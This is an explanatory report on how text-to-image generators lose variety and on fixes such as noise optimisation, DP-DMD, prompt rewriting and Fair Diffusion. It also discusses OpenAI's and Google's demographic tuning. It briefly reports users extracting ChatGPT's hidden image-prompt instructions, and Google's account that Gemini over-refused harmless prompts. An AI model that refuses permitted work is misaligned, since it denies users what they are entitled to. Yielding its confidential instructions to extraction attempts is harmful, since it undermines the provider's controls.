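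Ho and Salimans measured the effect of guidance on a generator that drew small pictures from category labels, such as a breed of dog. As they increased γ from 1.1 to 5, the Inception score, which is high when a classifier can easily tell what each picture shows, rose from 66 to 260. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares a whole set of pictures with real photographs and is better when lower, rose from 1.55 to 26.2. Part of that rise may come from colour, because the strongly guided pictures were also oversaturated. Ho and Salimans describe guidance as a way to improve quality while reducing diversity, and warn that this could do harm where some groups are already rare in the data.

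The formula leaves an even split unchanged if both versions fit the caption equally well. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) developed a mathematical model in which such a split can still become uneven, because guidance pulls images towards the one that the generator would make from a starting grid of zeros. They tested this on FLUX-Klein-9B with prompts whose images split almost evenly at γ = 1, for example between two flower colours or between subjects facing left and right. A grid of zeros gave distorted pictures, so they instead used ordinary noise with its broad patterns removed. When they generated images from the same 512 starting grids at each guidance scale, a growing share matched the version from this altered noise as guidance increased.

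The other version never disappeared, even at high guidance, which also agrees with their model. But the model assumes that images made with and without a prompt are equally spread out, an assumption that Pfrommer and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

Long prompts also narrow the output. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts of 250 to 450 words with only their first sentence and only their first three sentences. On all four generators tested, the Vendi score of six images fell as the prompt grew. Some of that is what the user asked for, since a longer prompt specifies more, but details that the prompt never mentioned, such as hairstyle and background, also became more alike.

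### Distillation into faster generators

Guidance runs the network twice per step, and a generator often takes dozens of steps. Companies therefore use distillation, which trains a fast generator (the student) to reproduce in a few steps what a slow one (the teacher) does in many. The student can inherit the loss of variety that guidance caused in the teacher, and it can lose more during its own training.

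Distribution matching distillation (DMD), a common method, trains the student to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(student‖teacher), which penalises missing labels only lightly. Suppose the teacher draws red cars 60 per cent of the time. A student that draws only red ones has a divergence of ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, whereas a student that sometimes draws a kind of car the teacher never draws has an infinite divergence. A perfect copy of the teacher would score 0, so the objective does not require the student to collapse. But a student with only a few steps often can't copy its teacher perfectly, and leaving out rare versions then brings a smaller penalty than adding ones the teacher never draws.

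In *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of diversity. They generated nine images per prompt, embedded them with DINO, a network trained on images without captions, and scored diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.240 with 30 steps, and its four-step DMD student scored 0.137, 43 per cent lower. With SDXL as the teacher, the score halved from 0.219 to 0.109. An automatic rating of picture quality hardly changed in either case, so someone who looked at one image at a time would have little sign of the loss.

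The amount of variety lost depends on the distillation method. Hyper-SD, which imitates the teacher's path from noise to picture, scored 0.234 for diversity against 0.230 for the slow model in the same comparison, but its quality rating was lower, at 4.27 against 4.67. Wu and colleagues caution that the fast models in this second comparison also differed in training data and settings.

### Training on preference scores

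To build a preference score, researchers show people images made from the same prompt, ask which they prefer, and train a model to predict the answers. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are scores of this kind. Developers can then adjust a generator so that its images score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original generator. If p(x) is the original distribution for a prompt, r(x) the score and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal outcome is proportional to

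p(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

If two equally common colours have scores that differ by 0.2, and β = 0.1, the preferred colour would get 88 per cent of the images and the other would get 12 per cent. A slight but consistent preference can thus become a large difference in shares, much as a slight difference in fit does under guidance.

These scores rate one image at a time, so ten copies of the best image average higher than ten different good ones. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2025) adjusted the starting noise of the fast generator SDXL-Turbo, which raised the variety of sets of four images, measured by Vendi score, from 2.00 to 3.65. HPSv2 fell slightly, from 0.263 to 0.260, and PickScore from 0.224 to 0.219, so training on either score would not have rewarded the extra variety. Because they changed only the starting noise, the experiment doesn't measure how much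 variety preference training removes.

The distillation results also support this, but less clearly. The DMD student of Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 1.189 on ImageReward, compared with 1.007 for its more varied teacher. The SDXL student was also less varied than its teacher, but it scored slightly lower on ImageReward (0.951 against 1.016).

### Adding noise to the text condition

Every image in a set normally gets the same encoded prompt, so one fix is to vary the encoding. *CADS* (Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to the encoded prompt at the start of generation and gradually reduces it to zero. The early steps, which settle the layout, follow a noisy version of the prompt, and the later steps follow the exact one. The method requires no retraining and made images more varied at high guidance scales, but the benefit was smaller for Stable Diffusion, which was already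 fairly varied.

In *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions*, Dehayem Kenfouo, Zweig and colleagues (2026) tested CADS on 500 COCO captions, with five images each. They measured prompt alignment with CLIPScore, the similarity CLIP finds between an image and its prompt. CLIPScores in this report are multiplied by 100 and are comparable only within a study, because studies use different versions of CLIP. On SDXL, CADS raised the Vendi score from 4.50 to 4.63 and lowered the CLIPScore from 32.0 to 31.8. The Vendi gain looks small partly because the maximum for five images is 5. The average DINO similarity between images fell from 0.69 to 0.64.

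The paper's own method replaces the random noise with calculated changes. It finds the directions in which a small change to the encoded prompt alters the image most, then shifts the prompt in a different one of those directions for each image. On SDXL this lowered the DINO similarity to 0.56, but it also lowered the CLIPScore, to 31.4. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, CADS produced more varied sets of images.

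Ruan and colleagues say that random changes to a long prompt can also lose part of its meaning. To limit how far any image can stray, they place about 50 points at a fixed distance from the original encoded prompt, choose one at random for each image, and add a little noise.

### Pushing the images apart

Particle guidance generates a set of images together and, at each step, moves them away from one another. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (Bhat, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested it on FLUX.1-dev with sets of eight images. The Vendi score rose from 2.77 to 3.16, but the average DINO distance between images rose only from 0.57 to 0.58. Generation took almost twice as long and needed a lot of memory.

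Pushing images apart can make them match the prompt less well if nothing keeps them close to it. In *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues steered each new image to raise the Vendi score of the set so far. They used prompts that named an object and a world region, and compared the results with real photographs from GeoDE. Recall, roughly the share of real photographs that resemble some generated image, rose from 0.337 to 0.470. But CLIPScore, calculated from the worst-matching tenth of the images for each object, fell from 24.2 to 18.0. An average over all images could hide such failures.

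They then added two real photographs of the object and steered each new image to be close to them but different from the earlier images. Recall rose further, to 0.493, and CLIPScore recovered to 25.4. Unlike the Vendi score alone, the real photographs provided information about which differences were plausible.

Bhat and colleagues push apart the network's internal features instead of the noisy grids. When they added random noise to the grids, the pictures broke up, but when they added it to the features, the pictures changed and stayed mostly intact. FLUX.1-dev processes each step through 57 blocks of layers, and their method, feature self-guidance, intervenes after the second:

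1. The software starts eight images from fresh noise and runs the first two blocks.
2. It calculates G = log(average of exp(s / τ)), where s is the cosine similarity between the features of two images and τ is a constant, set to 0.5. The most similar pairs contribute most to G.
3. It changes the features in 30 small moves, each of which lowers G and so makes the images less alike.
4. It runs the changed features through the second block again, which brings them back towards the kind of features that the block normally produces.
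5. It mixes 40 per cent of this corrected version with 60 per cent of the pushed-apart version and passes the mixture to the remaining 55 blocks.

The software does this only while the grid is at least 80 per cent noise, when the layout is not yet fixed. The Vendi score rose from 2.77 to 3.57 out of a possible 8, and CLIPScore fell from 32.43 to 32.05. Generation time rose only from 1.59 to 1.70 seconds, because the software changes the features directly instead of working back through earlier blocks. The images must be generated together, so the method doesn't suit a service that delivers them one by one.

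### Optimising the starting noise

The starting noise strongly influences the picture, so software can also search for a better set of noise grids without changing the generator. Harrington and colleagues start with four random grids and generate the images. They score the set for diversity and each image for quality, calculate how every number in the grids affects the combined score, and adjust the grids to raise it. They repeat this until the set is diverse enough or they reach a limit, often 100 rounds. The method suits fast generators because every round produces a complete set of images.

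On 553 short prompts, SDXL-Turbo's average DINO distance rose from 0.588 to 0.784 and its CLIPScore from 33.5 to 34.9. The quality score in this test was based on CLIP, so the rise in CLIPScore is not independent evidence of better alignment. On long prompts, averaging 67 words, the Vendi score of the fast generator FLUX.1-schnell rose from 1.79 to 2.32 out of 4, while its HPSv2 fell slightly.

Each round took about 0.35 seconds for SDXL-Turbo and 1.09 seconds for FLUX.1-schnell on one high-end graphics processor. A hundred rounds on SDXL-Turbo would take about 35 seconds, far longer than the original generation.

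Starting from "pink" noise also increased diversity, and it takes less computation. Pink noise is stronger in its broad patterns, while ordinary starting noise is equally strong at every scale. The switch raised SDXL-Turbo's DINO distance from 0.588 to 0.642 without any optimisation, but lowered CLIPScore from 33.5 to 32.8. This fits the finding by Pfrommer and colleagues that guided images drift towards the picture made from noise without broad patterns.

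### Preserving variety during distillation

Wu and colleagues change how the fast generator is trained, so users don't have to wait longer for images. Their method, DP-DMD, trains the generator's first step on a different task from the later steps, because the first step largely determines the image's layout.

For each training example, the teacher runs five of its 30 steps from some starting noise ε and produces a half-formed picture z, with a share t of noise left. The student's first step learns to predict, from the same ε, the direction (ε − z) / (1 − t), which leads straight from the noise to that half-formed picture. Different starting noise then leads to different layouts, as it does in the teacher. Ordinary DMD trains the other three steps and is blocked from altering the first. When the researchers removed the block, preference scores quickly improved but diversity fell.

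With Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the teacher, the student trained with this method had a DINO diversity score of 0.179, compared with 0.137 for ordinary DMD and 0.240 for the teacher. The method recovered about two fifths of the lost variety, and almost three fifths for SDXL. On a test of whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions, the Stable Diffusion student scored 65 per cent and its teacher 66. Its ImageReward score was slightly lower than with ordinary DMD, at 1.142 compared with 1.189. Training took 6,000 rounds on eight data-centre processors, so only people who can retrain the model can use this fix.

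### Choosing a varied set from many candidates

Another approach is to generate more images than needed and keep a varied selection. Parmar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation*, treat this as an optimisation problem. If q is the quality of a candidate, d the difference between two candidates and λ the weight on difference, the software looks for the subset with the largest

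Σ q + λ Σ d

where the first sum covers the chosen images and the second covers all pairs of them. Suppose cars A and B both have a quality of 0.9 and differ by only 0.1, while car C has a quality of 0.8 and differs from A by 0.6. With λ = 1, A and B together score 1.9 and A and C score 2.3, so the software keeps A and C. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose eight images from 64, which makes it impractical to score every subset. To save time, the method also discards candidates partway through generation.

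Selecting a varied set of images works only if the candidates already contain that variety. If the generator makes one refrigerator in fifty red by default, 64 candidates will include a red one about 73 per cent of the time, and 128 candidates about 92 per cent. Selection also helps less when the final set is larger, because fewer near-copies can be thrown away.

Bhat and colleagues compared several fixes on FLUX.1-dev, again with sets of eight. The methods they tested included interval guidance, which applies classifier-free guidance during only part of generation, and contrastive noise optimisation, which adjusts the starting noise before generation begins.

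| Method | Vendi score (maximum 8) | CLIPScore | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2.77 | 32.43 | 1.59 |
| Interval guidance | 2.88 | 32.46 | 1.59 |
| Particle guidance | 3.16 | 32.22 | 2.94 |
| Contrastive noise optimisation | 3.46 | 31.97 | 1.75 |
| Scaling Group Inference, 8 of 64 | 3.37 | 32.49 | 2.86 |
| Scaling Group Inference, 8 of 128 | 3.61 | 32.37 | 4.55 |
| Feature self-guidance | 3.57 | 32.05 | 1.70 |

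Scaling Group Inference gave the best combination of variety and prompt alignment but took up to 2.9 times as long as independent sampling. It also had an advantage in the scoring, because it uses CLIP and DINO to help pick images. Feature self-guidance produced nearly as much variety and took little extra time, but it lost slightly more alignment. Even the best result was fewer than four effectively different images out of eight.

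### More difference, but which difference?

All of these methods increase difference in general, and the developer's choice of measure affects which kind of difference grows. Harrington and colleagues optimised the same generator for several measures in turn. Optimising for DINO distance raised it from 0.588 to 0.892 and raised the distance between the images' colours from 0.094 to 0.165. Optimising for colour distance raised that distance to 0.376, but raised DINO distance to only 0.661. Even the colour measure covers the whole picture, so four identical red cars under different skies can count as varied.

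CADS and feature self-guidance don't let users specify what should vary. Scaling Group Inference could in principle use a measure tied to one attribute, but someone would first have to name that attribute. Khanuja and colleagues later compared CADS and Scaling Group Inference with their own tool on attributes that users had requested.

Rewarding difference between every pair of images also does not account for the proportions a user wants. If someone asks for five red cars, two blue and one of each other colour, nothing in the reward makes the method stop at that mix.

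## Changing the words: users' prompts and hidden rewriting

A user without special software can change the mix of images only by changing the prompt. Under independent sampling, every image gets the same prompt. Naming a label, such as "red", pushes all the images towards it, while leaving the attribute out gives the generator's default shares. The prompt can't make three cars in ten red, because the generator draws each car without any information about the other nine.

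### One text for every image

People who ask for diversity in the prompt can get it within each picture rather than across the set of pictures. Michelessa and colleagues gave 20 people who didn't regularly use image generators a plain text box and a loose task, such as collecting pictures of doctors for a children's book. One participant wanted varied doctors, got a crowd of them in each picture, and doubted that the AI had understood. Another kept getting too many doctors and didn't know how to make the request clearer. A crowd is a reasonable response to the text, because "diverse doctors" in a caption would normally describe several people in one photograph, and prompts have no standard way of referring to the whole set.

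Offering alternatives in a prompt doesn't work reliably either. In *POET*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 28 people to make pictures for tasks such as a travel poster or a video-game character. One participant suggested jet skiing and a cruise as activities, and got boats but no jet ski or cruise ship. Even if a generator handled "or" perfectly, it would still determine how often each alternative appeared.

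Asking a generator to leave something out can make it appear. A participant designing a superhero wrote "Do not just use superman as an example character" and got characters that looked overwhelmingly like Superman. Others in the study also got things they had tried to exclude, and the generators in the DIMCIM tests similarly drew pillows on beds described as having none. A likely reason is that training captions mostly name what a picture shows, so the word "Superman" makes Superman more likely to appear regardless of the words around it. The user can instead describe a different hero, with another costume and build, but those details then apply to every image in the set.

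A label can also attach to the wrong object. One person interviewed by Michelessa and colleagues asked for vibrant colours in pictures of frogs, but the colours went to the background. Another, who wanted to vary the colour of a building, solved the same problem by writing "building color". In an example from OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar, and gave an ethnicity only for the man. When the word was "Asian", the woman tended to look Asian too, but "African" had no such effect.

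Adding a label can also reduce variety in attributes that the user never mentioned. Microsoft's *Understanding social biases through the text-to-image generation lens* compared DALL-E 2's pictures for "a portrait of an announcer" and "a portrait of a female announcer". It found that such additions changed who appeared, but often made the images less varied and lower in quality.

The remaining option is to write a separate prompt for each image. That works for ten cars and one attribute, but the effort grows quickly with more images and attributes. One target that Michelessa and colleagues set for images of doctors was 75 per cent women, equal thirds of Black, Asian and White people, half the scenes in a hospital and a quarter each in homes and offices, and 70 per cent photographs with the rest cartoons. These labels make 36 combinations (2 × 3 × 3 × 2), and the smallest set that meets every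 share exactly has 60 images. The researchers didn't ask anyone to try this with the text box because they expected it to be too tedious.

### What the wording does change

Wording does affect how much a set of images varies overall. Tang and colleagues measured this with a score they call W1KP (short for "Words of a Thousand Pictures"). They compute the distance between every two images in a set and compare it with the distances in a large reference collection of image pairs, each pair made from one prompt. A score of 0.99 means that the images in a set are, on average, closer together than 99 per cent of the reference pairs. To interpret the scores, they asked people to rate pairs as highly, moderately, slightly or not at all similar, and chose the cut-offs that best matched the ratings. With these cut-offs, the score put a pair in the right category 78 per cent of the time, compared with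 80 per cent for individual people.

They next took 1,000 real user prompts, made 20 images from each with SDXL, Google's Imagen and DALL-E 3, and checked 56 features of the wording. The table shows how some of these features correlate with image similarity, where a positive number means the images look more alike.

| Feature of the prompt | Correlation with similarity |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.30 |
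| Average sentence length | 0.27 |
| How concrete the words are | 0.25 |
| An adjective before a noun | 0.21 |
| The keyword "detailed" | 0.14 |
| Number of meanings per word | −0.18 |
| Length of the words' CLIP embeddings | −0.31 |

A second experiment used 500 single words as prompts, which removed the influence of the rest of the sentence. A word's concreteness and multiple meanings still affected how much the pictures varied. "Cowboy" produced less varied pictures than "concept", and "tomato" less varied pictures than "saw", which can be a tool or a verb.

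These correlations are modest, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation between prompts. They do suggest that cutting adjectives and style keywords will tend to make a set of images more varied, but the user has little control over what changes, as the looser of the two orange-ball prompts showed.

Tang and colleagues also tested how often one prompt can be reused before the images start repeating. They made 300 images from each of 50 prompts and looked for the point at which the two closest images in a set became highly similar. Imagen reached it after 10 to 50 images, and SDXL and DALL-E 3 after 50 to 200. One close pair is a minor fault in a set of 200 images, which contains 19,900 pairs. But the results are less reassuring for a user with four pictures, because pairs with the same composition and style typically counted as only moderately similar,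 so a small set could share both without coming near the threshold.

OpenAI's software normally edits prompts before DALL-E 3 receives them, so in these tests the researchers began each DALL-E 3 prompt with an instruction not to add detail.

### Rewriting by the provider

With prompt rewriting, a language model can change the prompt before each image, writing "a female firefighter" for one and "a male firefighter" for the next. If it chooses each with a probability of one half, the set will be roughly even. The provider can therefore steer the distribution in a way that a user with one prompt cannot, and the user may not notice.

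OpenAI began adjusting the people in DALL·E 2's images in July 2022. Its announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, describes a technique that applied when a prompt mentioned a person, such as a firefighter, without giving race or gender. The aim was to reflect "the diversity of the world's population". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique as without it. The announcement doesn't explain how the technique works or give the starting rate, so it's hard to tell how varied the images became.

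OpenAI was more open about how it rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3, released in 2023. Users typed a request into ChatGPT, and its underlying language model, GPT-4, wrote the prompt for the image generator. In an early trial, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI therefore tuned ChatGPT to describe people more diversely when the request did not specify their characteristics. Given "A portrait of a veterinarian", ChatGPT then wrote several scenes with different people.

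OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can change what a prompt means, introduce the language model's biases and go against what a particular user wants. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. OpenAI also scored how well the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines, though the scores are only meaningful relative to one another. Tuning ChatGPT's instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second rewrite by another language model raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched without the second rewrite, partly because it made users wait longer.

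Users soon got ChatGPT to reveal its instructions. Under the version quoted in The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI*, people in the same occupation should not all have the same gender or race. ChatGPT was to write "diverse" only for groups of more than three people, and to specify traits directly for smaller groups. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, quotes a rule that every person in every image should get a stated descent and gender. According to *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), the developer had asked for a child called Kate cooking with friends, and the rewritten prompt assigned the children five ethnicities.

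Popular AI also cites Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben's account of instructions that Leben extracted in December 2023. The instructions told ChatGPT to choose among several ancestries with equal probability, but that rule was gone by the following month. The rule effectively set a target distribution of equal shares, and the result depended on which ancestries were listed.

In March 2025 OpenAI introduced an image generator inside its GPT-4o model that builds images piece by piece instead of removing noise. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares this generator with DALL-E 3 on prompts that don't specify people's characteristics, with 20 images per prompt. The table gives the results for pictures of individuals.

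| | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Images showing women | 14% | 21% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Images showing white people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |

GPT-4o was more varied on every measure, but its images still varied little in gender. If every prompt had a 21 per cent chance of producing a woman in each image, fewer than one prompt in a hundred would give 20 images of the same gender, but 54 per cent did. For many prompts, GPT-4o must therefore have consistently produced men or consistently produced women. A user who asked for several images from one of those prompts would probably have seen no variety in gender. The test is also lenient, since one woman among 20 images is enough for a prompt to count as varied.

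OpenAI's more recent documents have less on this subject. The *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) describes a "thinking mode" that adds detail to a basic prompt and can make several images from it. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) deals mainly with blocking harmful images. Neither has a section on demographic representation or on rewriting prompts for diversity.

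Popular AI reports that one of OpenAI's current interfaces for developers still revises image prompts automatically. It returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt", so developers can at least read what changed. Rewriting also has drawbacks unrelated to demographics. In a study that the newsletter cites, 1,891 people wrote more than 18,000 prompts to try to reproduce particular images. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2, but automatic rewriting removed 58 per cent of that advantage. Added details may help someone with a vague request, but they are of little use to people who know exactly what they want.

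### Gemini's images of February 2024

In early February 2024 Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini. Within three weeks users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and requests for images of white people that it had apparently refused (Gizmodo, *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery*, 2024). Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke". On 22 February Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024).

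The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for Google Search, published an explanation. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players probably wants to see more than one ethnicity. But a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what it describes. Raghavan named two faults:

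1. The tuning had failed to allow for cases that clearly should not show a range.
2. Over time, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it took them to be sensitive.

Only the first fault concerns the distribution of people in the images. It came from treating an attribute as open because the prompt didn't mention it. Neither a request for German soldiers of 1943 nor a request for a doctor mentions ethnicity, but the date and the army largely determine it for the soldiers, while it is open for the doctor. A rule that diversifies people whenever the prompt leaves out their ethnicity will therefore get the soldiers wrong. Raghavan referred only to "tuning", which leaves it unclear whether Google had trained the model to vary people, rewritten the prompts, or both.

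Google kept the generation of images of people switched off and promised to improve it significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on. Raghavan also warned that Gemini might still occasionally produce embarrassing or offensive results.

OpenAI tests for the same fault. In 2025 it gave its generators prompts such as "The founding fathers", where the context determines who should appear, and checked whether the people in the pictures matched. DALL-E 3 scored 92 per cent and GPT-4o 97 per cent. OpenAI applies the test only when the user hasn't specified demographics. If the user asks for a historically inaccurate picture, the generator should follow the request.

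### Measuring too little and too much

*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivBench, a test that measures both lack of diversity and overcorrection. It has 60 entries. Twenty, such as "CEO" and "farmer", leave gender and race open. Twenty have a fixed gender, such as "pope" and "actress", and twenty have a fixed race, such as "samurai" and "Maasai person". The researchers checked the fixed attributes against Wikipedia and Wikidata. Each generator made 100 images per entry, and a vision-language model labelled them as male or female and as African, East Asian, Indian or Western.

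The test uses two measures from information retrieval. Precision is the share of drawn labels that are correct, so it falls when a generator diversifies too much. Recall is the share of possible labels that the generator drew, so it falls when a generator diversifies too little. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table shows three simple cases for gender.

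| Request | Labels that fit | Labels drawn | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | Male, female | Male | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| CEO | Male, female | Male, female | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pope | Male | Male, female | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

F1 therefore penalises leaving out female CEOs and drawing female popes equally, which is partly a value judgement. The definitions also depend on which labels appear, not how often, so images of 99 male CEOs and one female CEO could count as full recall.

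Friedrich and colleagues tested nine generators: four versions of Stable Diffusion, two of FLUX.1, DALL-E 3, Imagen 3 and Adobe's Firefly. Nearly all had high precision, meaning they rarely included people who didn't belong. Recall varied widely, and most generators showed much less variety than the open entries allowed. Firefly, the exception, had the highest recall and the best F1, but lower precision than the others. DALL-E 3 came second on F1, mainly because of its precision. Too little diversity was by far the more common failure, at least on these entries.

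Imagen 3's high precision doesn't show how well the Gemini app would have performed. Friedrich and colleagues name Imagen 3 as the model behind the February images, but according to Raghavan it was Imagen 2, and Google had tuned the app separately from the underlying model.

The researchers then tried three ways of making Stable Diffusion 3.5 more diverse. The first steered each image towards a randomly chosen gender and race, regardless of the prompt. This raised diversity, but it did so for popes as well as for CEOs. The other two first used the language model Llama 3 to complete a sentence about the gender and descent of, say, a pope's face, repeating this several times and taking the majority answer. One method used the answer to decide which attributes to steer, and the other wrote suitable attributes into the prompt. Rewriting the prompt scored highest on precision, recall and F1, ahead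 of Firefly and both steering methods.

This is good evidence that checking the context first can prevent much of the overcorrection seen in Gemini, but weaker evidence about rewriting in everyday use. Each entry is a word or short phrase, while real prompts describe scenes, and Dai and colleagues found that naming an attribute in a strongly stereotyped scene often failed. Some entries are also questionable, such as "Olympic medal winner", which is listed as having a fixed race although medallists come from every part of the world.

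### Who should choose the shares?

If neither the provider nor the user sets the distribution of attributes, it comes from the training images and the later steps that narrow the output. Leaving the generator alone is therefore no more neutral than adjusting it. The dispute is about who should adjust it and what should happen when nobody does.

Supporters of a provider's default can point out that most people probably never change a setting. OpenAI mentions that users can adjust the results through personalisation settings or by naming attributes in the prompt, but gives no figures on how many do. If few do, the default determines what most generated pictures look like, including for people who see them without writing a prompt. The provider is also better placed to notice a skew. A teacher who wants a picture of a scientist may look at only one, but it takes many images from the same prompt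 to see that nearly all of them show men.

Users may also overlook a lack of variety or prefer it. When Han and colleagues asked people to judge how different two images were, many relied on one or two obvious features, such as gender, terrain or lighting. One participant favoured male-looking superheroes because they seemed more likely to appeal to a wide audience. In such cases, letting users choose would preserve the stereotype.

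Somebody has to choose the proportions for a default, and OpenAI has described or used three different aims in three years. In 2022 it wanted the people in DALL-E 2's images to reflect the world's population. The instructions extracted in December 2023 gave equal probabilities to a list of ancestries, which can't match the world's population unless the groups happen to be the same size. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that no single "correct" balance followed from its data, and that it eventually wanted images better suited to each user's location. Each aim is defensible, but they would produce noticeably different images of doctors.

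A provider also doesn't know what the pictures are for. Someone designing a recruitment campaign may want an even split of men and women among engineers, while someone illustrating a report on the profession may want the real proportions. A storyboard needs the same character in every frame, and Popular AI cites a user who complained in 2022 that DALL-E 2 kept changing a character's ethnicity between images. Michelessa and colleagues argue that no automatic method can cover every kind of diversity, since what counts as diverse depends on the user's needs. Their argument is strongest for attributes such as pose, colour and style, where a provider has little reason to prefer one distribution over another. It is weaker for gender and ethnicity, because the choice affects people other than the user, and because users can remove a group from the pictures as easily as they can add one.

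The two positions are compatible as long as users can override the default. A default that checks the context first would cover the many people who don't specify attributes, and those who care about the result could replace it. But naming an attribute in the prompt is a poor override, because it replaces the provider's mix with the same label for every image. Someone who wants seven women and three men needs a control that applies to the whole set, or a language model that will write ten different prompts to match.

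## DiffusionWorldViewer: setting the demographics of an image set

*DiffusionWorldViewer* (De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2023), a web tool from MIT, was an early attempt at a control that applies to the whole image set. It shows the gender, race and age of the people in the generated images and lets the user choose different proportions of each before the images are regenerated. The team took the steering method from researchers who had tried it earlier that year on pictures of people at work.

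### A coin toss for each image

*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) steers the share of each group in an image set by making a random choice for each image. When someone asks for a firefighter, the software finds the word in a table of instructions. For each image, it then randomly chooses whether to steer towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. With equal odds, the target is equal shares, and with 70/30 odds, it is a 70/30 split. Any user can write the table, so the provider doesn't have to set the target.

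They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with about 150 occupations and 250 portraits of each. A face classifier counted the people who looked female, and the researchers treated a share of 46 to 54 per cent as balanced. They split the occupations into those whose training photographs showed mostly women and those whose photographs showed mostly men. Steering moved the median share in both groups from outside the balanced range to inside it.

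Some occupations still fell outside the range, partly by chance. Even with perfect steering, nearly one in five sets of 250 images would fall outside it. "Dishwasher" was outside the range for a different reason, probably that the word also names a machine.

Other methods also aim for chosen demographic shares, but they are for developers. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, retrained a generator with a target of 75 per cent young and 25 per cent old people while balancing gender and race. *FairGen* (2025) presents a way to match any predefined distribution during generation, but does not specify which distribution is fair.

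### Pushing an image without rewording the prompt

Fair Diffusion and DiffusionWorldViewer both use semantic guidance, which *SEGA* (2023) introduced. It extends classifier-free guidance with one more noise estimate, made from a short description of a concept such as "female person":

ε̃ = ε(z) + γ × (ε(z, c) − ε(z)) + s × top(ε(z, e) − ε(z))

The first two terms are ordinary guidance with the prompt c. In the last term, e is the encoded concept and s is the strength of the push. "Top" keeps only the largest differences, usually 1 to 5 per cent of the numbers in the grid, and sets the rest to zero. A minus sign before the last term pushes the image away from the concept. To turn a portrait of a king into a portrait of a queen, the software pushes the image away from "male" and towards "female" while keeping "king" in the prompt.

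The software can also start pushing only after the layout has settled, so that the push mostly changes details such as the face.

Adding "female" to the prompt instead changes the text that guides the whole picture from the first step. In *SEGA*'s example, "a house at a lake", naming an art style in the prompt rearranged the scene, even with the same starting noise, whereas semantic guidance changed the style and kept the composition. With semantic guidance, the user also doesn't have to work out where in the prompt to put a new word. But it doesn't attach the concept to a particular person, so in a picture of a family dinner, a push towards "70+ year old person" could age anyone at the table.

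The method works well on simple portraits. The researchers generated 250 faces, added features such as glasses, a smile or a beard, and asked people whether each feature was there. A single push succeeded in 95 per cent of cases. With four pushes at once, all four succeeded in 91 per cent of faces for one combination and 76 per cent for another, though each of these tests used only about 50 faces. Semantic guidance also reproduces the generator's stereotypes, since a push towards "female" moves the image towards whatever the generator associates with women.

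### Choosing a target for five images

DiffusionWorldViewer puts this method behind a set of charts and buttons.

1. The user types a prompt, and Stable Diffusion draws five images.
2. A classifier called FairFace gives each image its most likely label for gender (male or female), race (seven groups) and age (nine groups, from 0–2 to 70 and over).
3. The tool shows the three attribute distributions as bar charts.
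4. The user chooses a target distribution with one of four settings.
5. For each image, the tool draws one label per attribute at random, weighted by the target shares. One image might get "female person", "black person" and "30–39 year old person".
6. Semantic guidance pushes the image towards all three labels, and the new images appear beside the originals.

The table shows the gender distribution each setting would produce if the first five images showed four men and one woman. The figures for the slider assume that it mixes the two distributions in proportion.

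| Setting | Source of the target | Target shares, men to women |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Equal shares for every group | 50 to 50 |
| US demographics | US census | About 50 to 50 |
| Absolute | Groups that the user ticks | 0 to 100 if the user ticks only "female" |
| Relative | A slider from the generator's default to equal shares | 80 to 20 at one end, 65 to 35 halfway, 50 to 50 at the other end |

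De Simone and colleagues describe the absolute setting as a way to specify a distribution, but users operate it with check boxes, which give them more control over which demographics appear than over how often each one does. The bar charts beside the new images show the chosen target, so users can't see from them how close the images came to it.

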